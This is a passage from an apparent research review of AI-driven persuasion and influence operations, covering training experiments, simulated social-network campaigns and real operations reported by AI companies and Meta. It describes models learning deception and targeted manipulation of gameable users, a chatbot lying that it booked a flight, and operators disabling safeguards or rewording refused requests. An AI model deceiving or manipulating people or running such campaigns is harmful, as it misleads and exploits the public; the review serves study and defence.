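El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this argument in simulated markets, elections and social media. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 products, election candidates or news stories, the model being trained wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned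 to predict the audience's reasons.

El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items for each task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Trained model's win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
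| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when its source said at least 78. The share of election messages with populist rhetoric also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

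The abstract makes the effects sound larger than they are. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is an increase in Qwen's deceptive posts from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. That is a real change, but in sales each model wrote only about four more deceptive messages, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The gains are measured by win rates in head-to-head contests, not by sales or votes.

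The trained models don't seem to have won through deception. The trained Llama model's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, and its deceptive pitches would have added only about 1.3 points even if every one had won. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that GPT-4o classified as honest. The extra deception looks more like a side effect, similar to the additional false claims chatbots made when Hackenburg and colleagues asked them for more facts.

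El and Zou also repeated the training with a different simulated audience, whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misleading sales claims increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of four comparisons. The drift therefore depends partly on the audience, and campaigns that learn from different groups could pick up different habits.

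The researchers checked only one result with real people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same as its win rate in the simulation. This shows that training on a simulated audience can improve a message for real people, although the test didn't measure how they would have reacted to the false claims.

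### Finding the users who can be manipulated

An average can also hide manipulation of a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users treated the chatbot as a therapist and wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made a minority of them "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for that encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice.

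Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Someone reading 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a one in three chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

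Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop this, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In one test, a chatbot had learned to lie that it had booked a flight when it couldn't, because users disliked hearing about errors. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of the trip.

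These experiments are two years old. Because the researchers designed the gameable users to reward bad behaviour, the results show what a model can learn if such users exist, but they don't measure how many real people would respond that way. An equivalent agent in a persuasion campaign might give most residents accurate figures about the bus lane and frighten the few who respond to fear.

### Invented evidence in a simulated court

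Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models directly on belief change instead of clicks or ratings. Their model played a prosecutor in real cases tried at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could tell when the prosecutor had made something up.

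Training made the prosecutor models much more persuasive. When a juror began at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of the two main models raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after 100 rounds. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. After training, the same models also invented claims more often when they played an estate agent and a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

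Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most closely associated with belief change. But logical argument was also associated with belief change, so the model could earn the reward without dishonesty. Wei and colleagues suggest that models learn whichever effective tactics are easiest to find during training.

They also tested whether the prosecutor could identify its own false claims by asking it to check them against the evidence. As training went on, it became worse at recognising the same invented claims, particularly when asked in the middle of a trial. Some of the inventions therefore seem to be errors that training rewarded, rather than deliberate lies.

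*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found much less drift in models whose business incentives gave them a reason to mislead customers. One model's deception rate was 21% before training and 23% to 25% after training that favoured the business. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning had no clear effect. Wei and colleagues used twice as much training, so the two results may be compatible, but they suggest that some rewards and settings produce far more deception than others.

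### Simulated listeners and small models

In all these deception experiments, models played the audience during training, and they may be easier to fool than real people. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a message for a false claim, which might reduce the drift. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing falsehoods, and that telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. If that holds for real campaigns, training on human responses would do little to encourage or discourage lying.

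The main models were also small, with between 4 and 8 billion weights, although Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in one with 27 billion. Larger models might make fewer accidental errors, or be better at finding tactics that work. Wei and colleagues cite a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, one of 2026's leading models, used misleading tactics to get better prices from suppliers. This shows that a large model can behave this way, but not that training on an audience's response caused it.

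### Adding honesty to the reward

Instructions alone don't seem to stop a model from using forbidden tactics. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor a list of forbidden tactics, which reduced their use by 6% to 14% at first, but the effect faded during training. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before using it. Training the model to recognise invented evidence didn't stop it from inventing evidence, even though it became almost perfect at spotting it.

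Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked much better. It more than halved the use of these tactics, though it reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced false or distorted claims. However, persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter during training, compared with at least three-quarters in the original runs without a list or penalty. The best results came from adding examples of honest persuasion by a stronger model before training with the penalty. The same model identified forbidden tactics during training and in the final test, so the prosecutor may partly have learned which tactics that model missed.

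Baidu's experiments show a similar trade-off in commercial advertising. When Wang and colleagues added predicted conversions to a reward that had covered only length and format, the predicted conversion rate rose from 0.13% to 0.45%, but a score for accuracy, relevance and compliance with advertising rules fell from 0.88 to 0.66. The final system also rewarded those qualities and variety in wording. The score rose to 0.94, and the predicted conversion rate fell to 0.20%. This system still outperformed Baidu's old model with real customers.

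*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that negotiates prices at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel company. The agent's reward includes rules against overpromising and inventing facts. In a live test on 9,653 conversations, its task completion rate was 5.9 percentage points higher than an older system's.

Baidu and Alibaba answer to customers and regulators, so they have good reasons to accept weaker persuasion in return for accuracy. Someone running an influence operation has fewer such reasons. The company that supplies the model can sometimes intervene. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement, and they did the election training on open-weight models instead.

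## Whole campaigns run by agents in simulated networks

The training experiments dealt with single messages and conversations, but a campaign also involves running accounts, getting posts seen and deciding what to do when a message fails. Researchers have tested whether agents can do all of this in simulated social networks, where software and language models play both the campaigners and the public. Simulation lets researchers avoid deceiving real people and run the same period twice, with and without the campaign.

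### Three kinds of actor and ten phases

The most complete of these experiments is IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues published in August 2026. It runs on OASIS, an open-source simulator of a social media platform with accounts, followers, posts and feeds. It has three kinds of actor:

- Civilians are the simulated public. Each has a personality, an account and a place in the follower network. Each also has a score from 0 to 10 for every belief the researchers measure, such as trust in public institutions.
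- Operators run the campaign's accounts. They look like ordinary users but receive private guidance.
- The manager has no account. It reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators guidance.

An operator sees only what its account would see on the platform, such as its feed and search results. A language model picks one action from a permitted list and writes any text the action needs in a separate step. Software then checks the action against the rules before it takes effect.

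The campaign has ten phases. The operators study the network (reconnaissance), draft storylines with the manager (narrative design) and set up their accounts (infrastructure). They publish the first material (content production), relay it through other accounts (laundering), bring it into wider conversations (integration) and keep it circulating (amplification). They then step back while civilians continue to come across the posts (absorption). The last two phases are adaptation and evaluation.

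In the adaptation phase, the manager compares the campaign's progress with its goal and can revise the guidance or send the campaign back to an earlier phase. If support for a bus lane had barely moved, for example, it might switch the operators from messages about journey times to messages about ambulances. The manager has better information than the earlier bus-lane agent did, because its summaries include how far civilians' beliefs have moved.

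Olejnik notes in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that people chose the belief to change, the direction of change and the operating limits before each run, and that the agents then chose every action. On Feng and colleagues' scale, people were observers. But the researchers also fixed the order of the phases and the conditions for moving between them, so the agents were carrying out a campaign plan that people had designed.

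### From an encounter to a change of belief

When the simulator records that a civilian has encountered a post, a language model acting as a judge rates the post's relevance to the belief, its direction and its persuasiveness. If the post qualifies, the civilian's score changes by

change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is the post's persuasiveness, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is a weight for that civilian. The weight r shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again, λ sets how fast this belief changes in general, d is the direction, and γ is the judge's confidence.

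Suppose a civilian's trust in public institutions is 5, and she sees a post attacking them. With invented values of 0.6 for persuasiveness, 0.5 for trust, 1 for both u and r, 0.2 for λ, −1 for direction and 0.8 for confidence, her score falls by 0.048 to 4.952. If r is 0.5 the second time she sees the post, her score falls by another 0.024.

The civilians' beliefs therefore change according to a rule the researchers wrote. If no weight is negative, a post can't backfire, though it may have no effect on a civilian. Real audiences can turn against whoever is trying to persuade them, as some of the chatbot users in Velez and colleagues' experiment did.

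### Directional lift

Civilians also influence each other, so their beliefs drift even without a campaign. To allow for this, Olejnik and colleagues matched each campaign run with a baseline run that had the same civilians, platform and rules but no operators or manager. They measured the campaign's effect as directional lift, the extra movement towards its goal:

lift = q × [(campaign end − campaign start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

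The terms in brackets are civilians' average scores, and q is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the score and −1 if it is meant to lower it. If trust falls from 5.0 to 4.6 with a campaign to lower it, and to 4.9 without one, the lift is 0.3.

The main experiments had 13 matched pairs of runs. Each run had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs also had 1,000 operators. All the actors used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. One campaign pursued two goals at once, and a separate one tried to lower trust in public institutions.

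| Goal | Lift on the 0 to 10 scale | Equivalent on a 0 to 100 scale | Share of evaluated encounters that changed a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 1.3 points | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 1.3 points | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 3.4 points | 90.4% |

All three lifts were too consistent across the pairs to be due to chance. They are modest for a campaign with one operator for every ten civilians. In a city of 500,000, that ratio would require 50,000 accounts. About half the civilians had at least one recorded interaction with an operator.

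The campaign against public institutions did best partly because nearly every encounter that the judge evaluated changed a belief. It also had more of these encounters, about 597,000 compared with 495,000 for each of the other goals. Civilians' scores became more spread out than in the baseline, which suggests that the effects on some civilians were much larger than the average of 0.336.

How much civilians discussed a topic was a poor guide to how much their beliefs changed. By the end of the two-goal campaign, 2.9% of the measured civilian posts were about trust in Russia and 1.0% were about eating insects, yet the two lifts in belief were almost identical. In the other campaign, 43% of the posts were about public institutions. The researchers didn't record topics in the baseline runs, so it's unclear how much of this discussion the campaigns caused.

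A larger run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. Olejnik describes the results of the larger runs as consistent with those of the smaller ones, but uses this run only to show that the system works at that size. Olejnik also cautions that the paper's results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

### Agents that organise themselves

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested how well agents coordinate with less direction than IO Factory's operators, who have a manager. The team, mostly from the University of Southern California and the University of Naples Federico II, simulated a network of 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary users for 50 rounds. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The researchers based the ordinary users on real Twitter accounts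 from the 2020 American election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign and half opposed it.

The experiment had three versions. In the simplest, each campaign agent was told only the goal. In another, it was also told who its teammates were. In the most organised version, the agents met every five rounds to review figures on their posts and engagement. Each agent proposed three ideas, and a coordinating agent combined them into a shared plan of up to five strategies.

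| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Regular reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average size of the chain of re-shares and comments | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

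Telling the agents who their teammates were produced more than half of the total gain in re-shares by ordinary users. Agents with this information copied messages that had already done well for the team, though nobody had told them to. One wrote that it was repeating a similar message because the earlier one had gained engagement and support. This is a simple form of learning from the audience, and it required no manager or further training.

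The improvements are uncertain because the researchers ran each version only three times. In the goal-only runs, the share of posts with the hashtag had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, larger than the 12-point difference between the simplest and most organised versions. Each round took about an hour of computing, and each run about two days. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), an article published by the university, reports that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents.

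Orlando and colleagues didn't measure beliefs, and they note that using a hashtag doesn't necessarily mean supporting the campaign. The more organised campaigns got more re-shares but didn't reach a more diverse audience. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated campaigns of this kind are "already technically possible". The experiment supports his claim for posting and coordination, but it isn't evidence that such campaigns persuade people.

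### Starting, amplifying or opposing a story

A campaign can introduce its own story or join an existing argument. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) at the University of Murcia in Spain compared these approaches in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*. Their networks had 1,000 users, and the campaign controlled between 4% and 45% of them. They ran each setting five times. Programmed rules governed the accounts' behaviour, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the text and analysed the discussion.

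| Campaign | Topic | Reach among ordinary users | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new story | Immigration | Low with few accounts, over 80% with 30% of accounts | Agreement fell without a campaign. Small campaigns slowed the fall and large ones raised agreement |
| Amplify the dominant story | China, Europe and the United States | Usually over 80%, even with 4% of accounts | Agreement rose anyway, and the campaign added little |
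| Reply against the dominant story | The Russia–Ukraine war | Over 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Agreement rose without a campaign and fell with one of any size |

Reach here means the share of ordinary users who read at least one campaign message. The amplifying campaign reached nearly everyone without changing many minds, so a platform that counted only views would have overestimated how persuasive it was.

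The researchers used a language model instead of a rule to simulate belief change. The model answered five questions about the story from each user's point of view, first without any posts and then at four stages with the posts the user had read so far. This allows a campaign to backfire, which IO Factory's rule doesn't seem to. However, the answers may reflect the model's own biases about immigration or the war as much as the campaign's messages.

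The counter-messaging campaign did best, but each campaign had a different topic, so the result could be due to the topic instead of the method. The feedback loop was also incomplete, because the accounts that amplified or replied read the discussion to choose their target but didn't check whether their earlier messages had worked. Buitrago López and colleagues call the threat "AI-enabled or hybrid" instead of fully autonomous, and they list adaptive campaigns as future work.

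### Propaganda without an audience

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* claims more than its experiment can support. Olejnik ran four small language models on consumer hardware and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions as eight political characters. The models never refused. The character affected the replies more than the model did, so a campaign could probably replace one small model with another fairly easily.

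Olejnik concludes that influence operations can now run from end to end on such hardware. The experiment automated only the writing and scoring of texts. The system did not deliver the replies to anyone, real or simulated, so it had no response to learn from.

The judge rated 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right characters' replies to an original post as extreme, depending on the model, and 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument. A campaign agent that argues with its critics could therefore become more extreme without any evidence that extremity persuades people. The judge was one of the four models that wrote the replies, so people might have rated the replies differently.

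### How the simulated public affects the result

Language models can change their opinions, or refuse to argue for one, for reasons that have little to do with a campaign. Nasim and Fay (2026) studied this in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* by running 992 simulations. In each, 30 agents discussed one of eight claims and rewrote their opinions in their own words after reading other agents' posts. In some runs, they also received messages from a campaign for the claim, a campaign against it, or both.

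Without any campaign, opinions drifted towards the scientific evidence. When both sides campaigned on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, this drift accounted for about two-fifths of the total change in opinion. IO Factory's baseline runs allow for this kind of drift.

The campaign agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which often declined to argue for false claims. When assigned to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, it argued the opposite in 97% of its messages. Anyone who looked only at the final opinions might have concluded that the public had resisted a persuasive campaign. The small models in Olejnik's experiment did not decline in this way. A simulation can therefore underestimate or overestimate a threat depending on which model runs the campaign.

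Nasim and Fay also replayed campaigns on a population whose opinions followed a mathematical formula, with the same network, starting attitudes and message deliveries. Both sides did best there by spending their budgets late, but with the language-model public, no pair of schedules was best for both sides. The side arguing for the claim generally did better when its opponent spent at a different time. The best strategy therefore depended on how the researchers had modelled the public. IO Factory also uses a formula, though a different one, so its manager could learn a strategy that works on the formula but not on people.

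The effects also didn't fade in any of the eight topics during the eight rounds after the campaigns stopped, which is suspicious. Rounds can't be converted into weeks, but most of the AI's effect on real people in Hackenburg and colleagues' longest study had disappeared after about ten months.

### Has anyone compared an adaptive campaign with a fixed one?

Agents have now completed all five steps of the loop in simulation, but this doesn't show that the loop makes a campaign more persuasive. IO Factory measures lift by comparing a campaign of 1,000 operators with no campaign. The same operators might have achieved the same lift if they had ignored every result and kept following their first guidance.

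The closest comparison is *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), in which Ren, Xie and colleagues placed 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones on OASIS. All the agents ran a small Qwen model. The malicious ones spread false news stories, reviewed how their posts had done, and wrote notes to guide their next decisions. Removing the reviews significantly reduced the campaign's harm, which the researchers measured by ordinary users' likes, reposts and comments. Preventing the agents from reading each other's notes also reduced the harm.

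This is the best evidence so far that feedback helps a simulated campaign, and the researchers repeated their experiments ten times. But the reviews gave the agents both information about their audience and an extra chance to think, and either could explain the improvement. The improvement was also in engagement, which can rise while persuasion falls, as Donati and Song found with hostile comments.

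Orlando and colleagues' results are harder to interpret as a test of feedback. Re-shares were 17% higher when agents held regular reviews than when they only knew their teammates, but the reviews came with a discussion and a shared plan. Even the agents that knew only the goal could see how users had reacted to their own posts, so no version ran without feedback. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compares a fixed imitation of past campaigns with agents trained to seek engagement. The trained agents scored higher, but the scores were a model's predictions of engagement, not responses from an audience.

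| Study | Steps the agents carried out | Outcome measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik and colleagues | All five | Belief, changed by a formula | No campaign |
| Orlando and colleagues | All five | Hashtag use and engagement | Three levels of coordination |
| Ren and colleagues | All five | Engagement | The same campaign without reviews |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | Write, deliver and observe the discussion, under programmed rules | Reach, and belief from a model's answers | No campaign, and campaigns of different sizes |
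| Nasim and Fay | Write, observe and revise | Belief, in the agents' own words | No campaign, and different schedules |
| Olejnik | Write | Fit with a political character | Different models and characters |

None of these studies compares how much adaptive and fixed campaigns change beliefs, and nobody else appears to have published such a comparison.

### The missing experiment

IO Factory already has most of what this comparison needs. Researchers could run each simulated public four times, with the same starting beliefs and network:

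| Version | Operators | What the manager receives |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | None | There is no manager |
| Fixed | 1,000 | No results, so the first guidance stays in force |
| Shuffled | 1,000 | Real results attached to the wrong messages |
| Adaptive | 1,000 | Real results attached to the right messages |

The shuffled version controls for the extra reasoning and more varied messages that come with reviewing results. A manager that reviews shuffled results just as often gets these benefits without learning which messages worked. Suppose the lifts were 0.10 for the fixed campaign, 0.12 for the shuffled one and 0.13 for the adaptive one. Reviewing the real results would have added 0.03, but only 0.01 of that would have come from accurate feedback.

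All three campaigns should be allowed the same number of posts. The adaptive one might still reach more civilians, which would be a benefit of feedback but would not show that its messages had become more convincing. To separate reach from persuasiveness, researchers could repeat the experiment with civilians encountering each campaign's posts equally often.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) tested whether four accounts would persuade 12 simulated users better than one account if each user saw exactly one campaign post per round. In 448 trials, on a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts did better than one by 0.06 points with smaller models and worse by 0.04 with larger models. Both differences were consistent with zero. In a simulation without equal exposure, a campaign with more accounts might look more persuasive only because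 more people saw its posts.

The judge that assesses final beliefs should be different from the one used for the manager's summaries. Otherwise the adaptive campaign could win by exploiting the first judge's mistakes. A version in which the manager sees only likes, comments and shares, as many real campaigns do, would also be useful. Comparing it with the adaptive version would show how much less effective a campaign is when it learns from engagement instead of belief.

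Thirteen sets of runs would probably be too few. If the difference between the adaptive and shuffled lifts varied from set to set with a standard deviation of 0.05 (an assumed figure), thirteen sets would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.04, which is almost a third of the whole lift in support for eating insects. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 200 sets.

Even then, the manager could improve its results only by getting more posts seen, having more trusted accounts publish them, or writing posts that the judge rates as clearer and more persuasive. To find out whether feedback helps to persuade real people, researchers could show volunteers messages from the fixed, shuffled and adaptive campaigns, then survey them and a control group that saw none.

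## Operations found in the real world

Nobody has compared adaptive and fixed campaigns on a live network, but real operations show which of the five steps operators have automated. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can read what operators ask their models to do, and from Meta, which can see how accounts behave on Facebook and Instagram. In many of the operations these companies exposed in 2025 and 2026, software wrote and posted messages with little supervision, and in a few it also measured the response. There is hardly any evidence of software using those measurements to change the next message.

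### Writing and posting

In March 2025, Anthropic described a service that sold influence to clients. Its operators used Anthropic's model Claude to decide when their accounts should like, comment on or share posts. This automated a delivery decision that troll farm staff would once have made. However, a model can choose whether to like a post based on the post's content, without any data on how people reacted to the account's earlier messages.

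Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine more influence operations. One person in Bangladesh ran one of the most automated, which promoted the Awami League, a party out of power since an uprising in 2024. A custom program asked Claude for fake news in batches, each with 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions, probably for another model to draw. The operator produced at least 100 batches, or 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, aimed at rural party supporters. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Once the stories had been turned into audio and video, a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead.

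That timetable makes a feedback loop unlikely. Like the bus-lane script with its forty prepared messages, the operation would have kept posting no matter how viewers reacted, unless the operator stepped in.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran a larger operation. Its system had Claude write articles or rewrite real ones for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The system sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, and the network's politics changed depending on who was paying. More than 250 fake accounts on X helped spread the articles.

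Other operators automated much less. In Kenya, one person had Claude turn talking points into batches of 50 tweets that would pass for spontaneous opinion, and used the same template to advertise shops. Some batches came with a button for copying all the tweets at once, which suggests that people posted them by hand.

According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), every covert network it described had used generative AI, some only to make profile photos. A commercial operation in Israel connected its accounts to an AI service that wrote comments to suit each post, so that the operation's main pages would look popular. It had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and targeted audiences in eight countries.

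Meta concluded that such systems can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". The Israeli example shows a system fitting its comments to the posts above them, but does not show it learning which comments work.

### Agents built on Chinese models

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 18 September 2026) describes the most autonomous campaigns reported so far, run by groups in China, Iran and Israel that had built agents from Chinese open-weight models. According to American officials and security researchers, hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves, then filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model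 from doing this.

The officials, who spoke anonymously, said that agents had handled every stage of the campaigns, "from the creation of the fake accounts to coordinating their messaging online". Both of those tasks belong to writing and delivery, and an agent could do them without checking whether anyone had changed their mind, so "every stage" doesn't necessarily mean all five steps of a closed loop. People with knowledge of the campaigns also called them crude, according to a reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026).

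Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026).

Meta's August report probably describes the same network. It covers 35 Iranian accounts with about 79,400 Instagram followers, which used the same disguise and also regularly tagged journalists. But Meta says only that some of the content was AI-generated, not that agents ran the accounts. It also says it has not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale". Both descriptions can be right. A few crude campaigns wouldn't count as extensive use, and although Meta can see that an account has posted a meme, it may not be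 able to tell whether an agent or an employee in Tehran chose it.

Private companies ran the two Israeli campaigns. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders used to work for NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware. Its agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election.

IntelEye denies that this was an influence campaign. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. He described the project as "defensive research and testing" into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, The Jerusalem Post reported. Posting on both sides of an argument is consistent with a test, although influence operations also do it to inflame disputes. The agents also commented on real people's posts,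 which Sellek said they did to boost engagement, without much success.

Such campaigns may still be unusual. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by Two Six Technologies, which sells monitoring of influence operations, found that inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X had halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company concluded that their operators were not widely using agents to create new ones. It could count only accounts it had recognised as inauthentic, so it might have missed a network of convincing agents. Even so, widespread use of automated accounts should have increased the count somewhat.

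### Measuring the response

In the Malaysian case in Anthropic's report, software tracked the response to the campaign. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections. Its operators used Claude to build a system that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and sorted Malaysian voters by constituency, using census data and millions of voter records. They also built dashboards that tracked likes and views for each person the accounts promoted, which totaled millions for one senior official.

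However, the dashboards counted likes and views that the fake accounts had generated. An operator could set how many artificial views each person should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of the prime minister. These counts can show a client that the software is running, but they contain no information about what Malaysians think. An agent that learned from them would only get better at producing fake views.

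In the largest operation on record, human employees measured the response to posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish regular reports on "cyber special operations". One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province. Another recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than one in 300, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

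The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) had already warned that writing such reports with AI could help operators refine their tactics in real time. A model that can summarise last month's results could also suggest what to post next. In the case OpenAI described in February, though, the user mainly wanted the model to edit the text.

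The same OpenAI report shows that view counts can be misleading. A Russian operator linked to Rybar, a network with a large Telegram following, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One had over 150,000 views and another had 57.

OpenAI attributes the gap mainly to how many followers each account had. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. The most-viewed tweet still got about three and a half times as many views per follower, which could reflect its wording, timing or luck. An agent that ranked the six tweets by views alone would have attributed a 2,600-fold difference to wording when it came mostly from the choice of account.

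A Russian campaign came closer to measuring opinion. According to Meta, a state-linked organisation called ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm combined propaganda with surveys in several countries. In the United States, they placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of the Russian president, on websites that publish for payment. At the same time, they distributed a survey asking whether Americans viewed him positively.

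However, the answers would have been hard to learn from, because many of the campaign's surveys used leading questions. The operators advertised the results as if they were trustworthy statistics, and biased answers are more useful for that than accurate ones. Meta doesn't mention a control group or say whether the answers changed what the campaign published.

### What made operators change course

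When operators changed their messages, the documented reason was usually a manager's feedback, a ban or a model's refusal. In one operation that OpenAI exposed, someone probably based in Russia used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics and gave it a manager's edits and detailed feedback. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator behind a pro-government radio station used Claude to help write contracts that required loyalty to the president and Russia. The operator then had staff articles scored against the station's political criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep. The Internet Research Agency had reviewed its staff in a similar way.

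Operators changed their methods more quickly after bans. Meta reported in March 2026 that it had removed an Iranian network of nearly 300 Instagram accounts, some with elaborate life stories. The operators soon returned with simpler, lower-quality accounts that mostly posted comments. They had adapted to Meta's enforcement rather than to their audience. In the Malaysian case, when Claude refused requests, the operator proposed milder wording for the same work.

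One campaign did revise a message within weeks, though probably not because of its results. In October 2025, the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan an attack on Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the operation seems to have gone ahead without it. Its accounts spread a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont" in awkward Japanese, and in November they began to use a more idiomatic version, apparently because someone had corrected the language. The campaign's YouTube videos had no more than four views each at the time, so there was little audience response to analyse.

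OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains the clearest reference to learning from an audience. Operators who probably worked for a private Chinese company, with provincial governments as clients, posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to edit work reports, one of which proposed combining ordinary Facebook posts with adverts and "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". People would direct this testing, as Upworthy's editors did with headlines. OpenAI doesn't report any test results, and most of the posts it found had little or no engagement.

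#### An agent that talked to its targets

The network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group known as the MEK, had the most capable system in Anthropic's report. Its members shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, which held approved sources, banned words and other standing instructions. These files let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session.

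The operators also had the agent impersonate a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. The network analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

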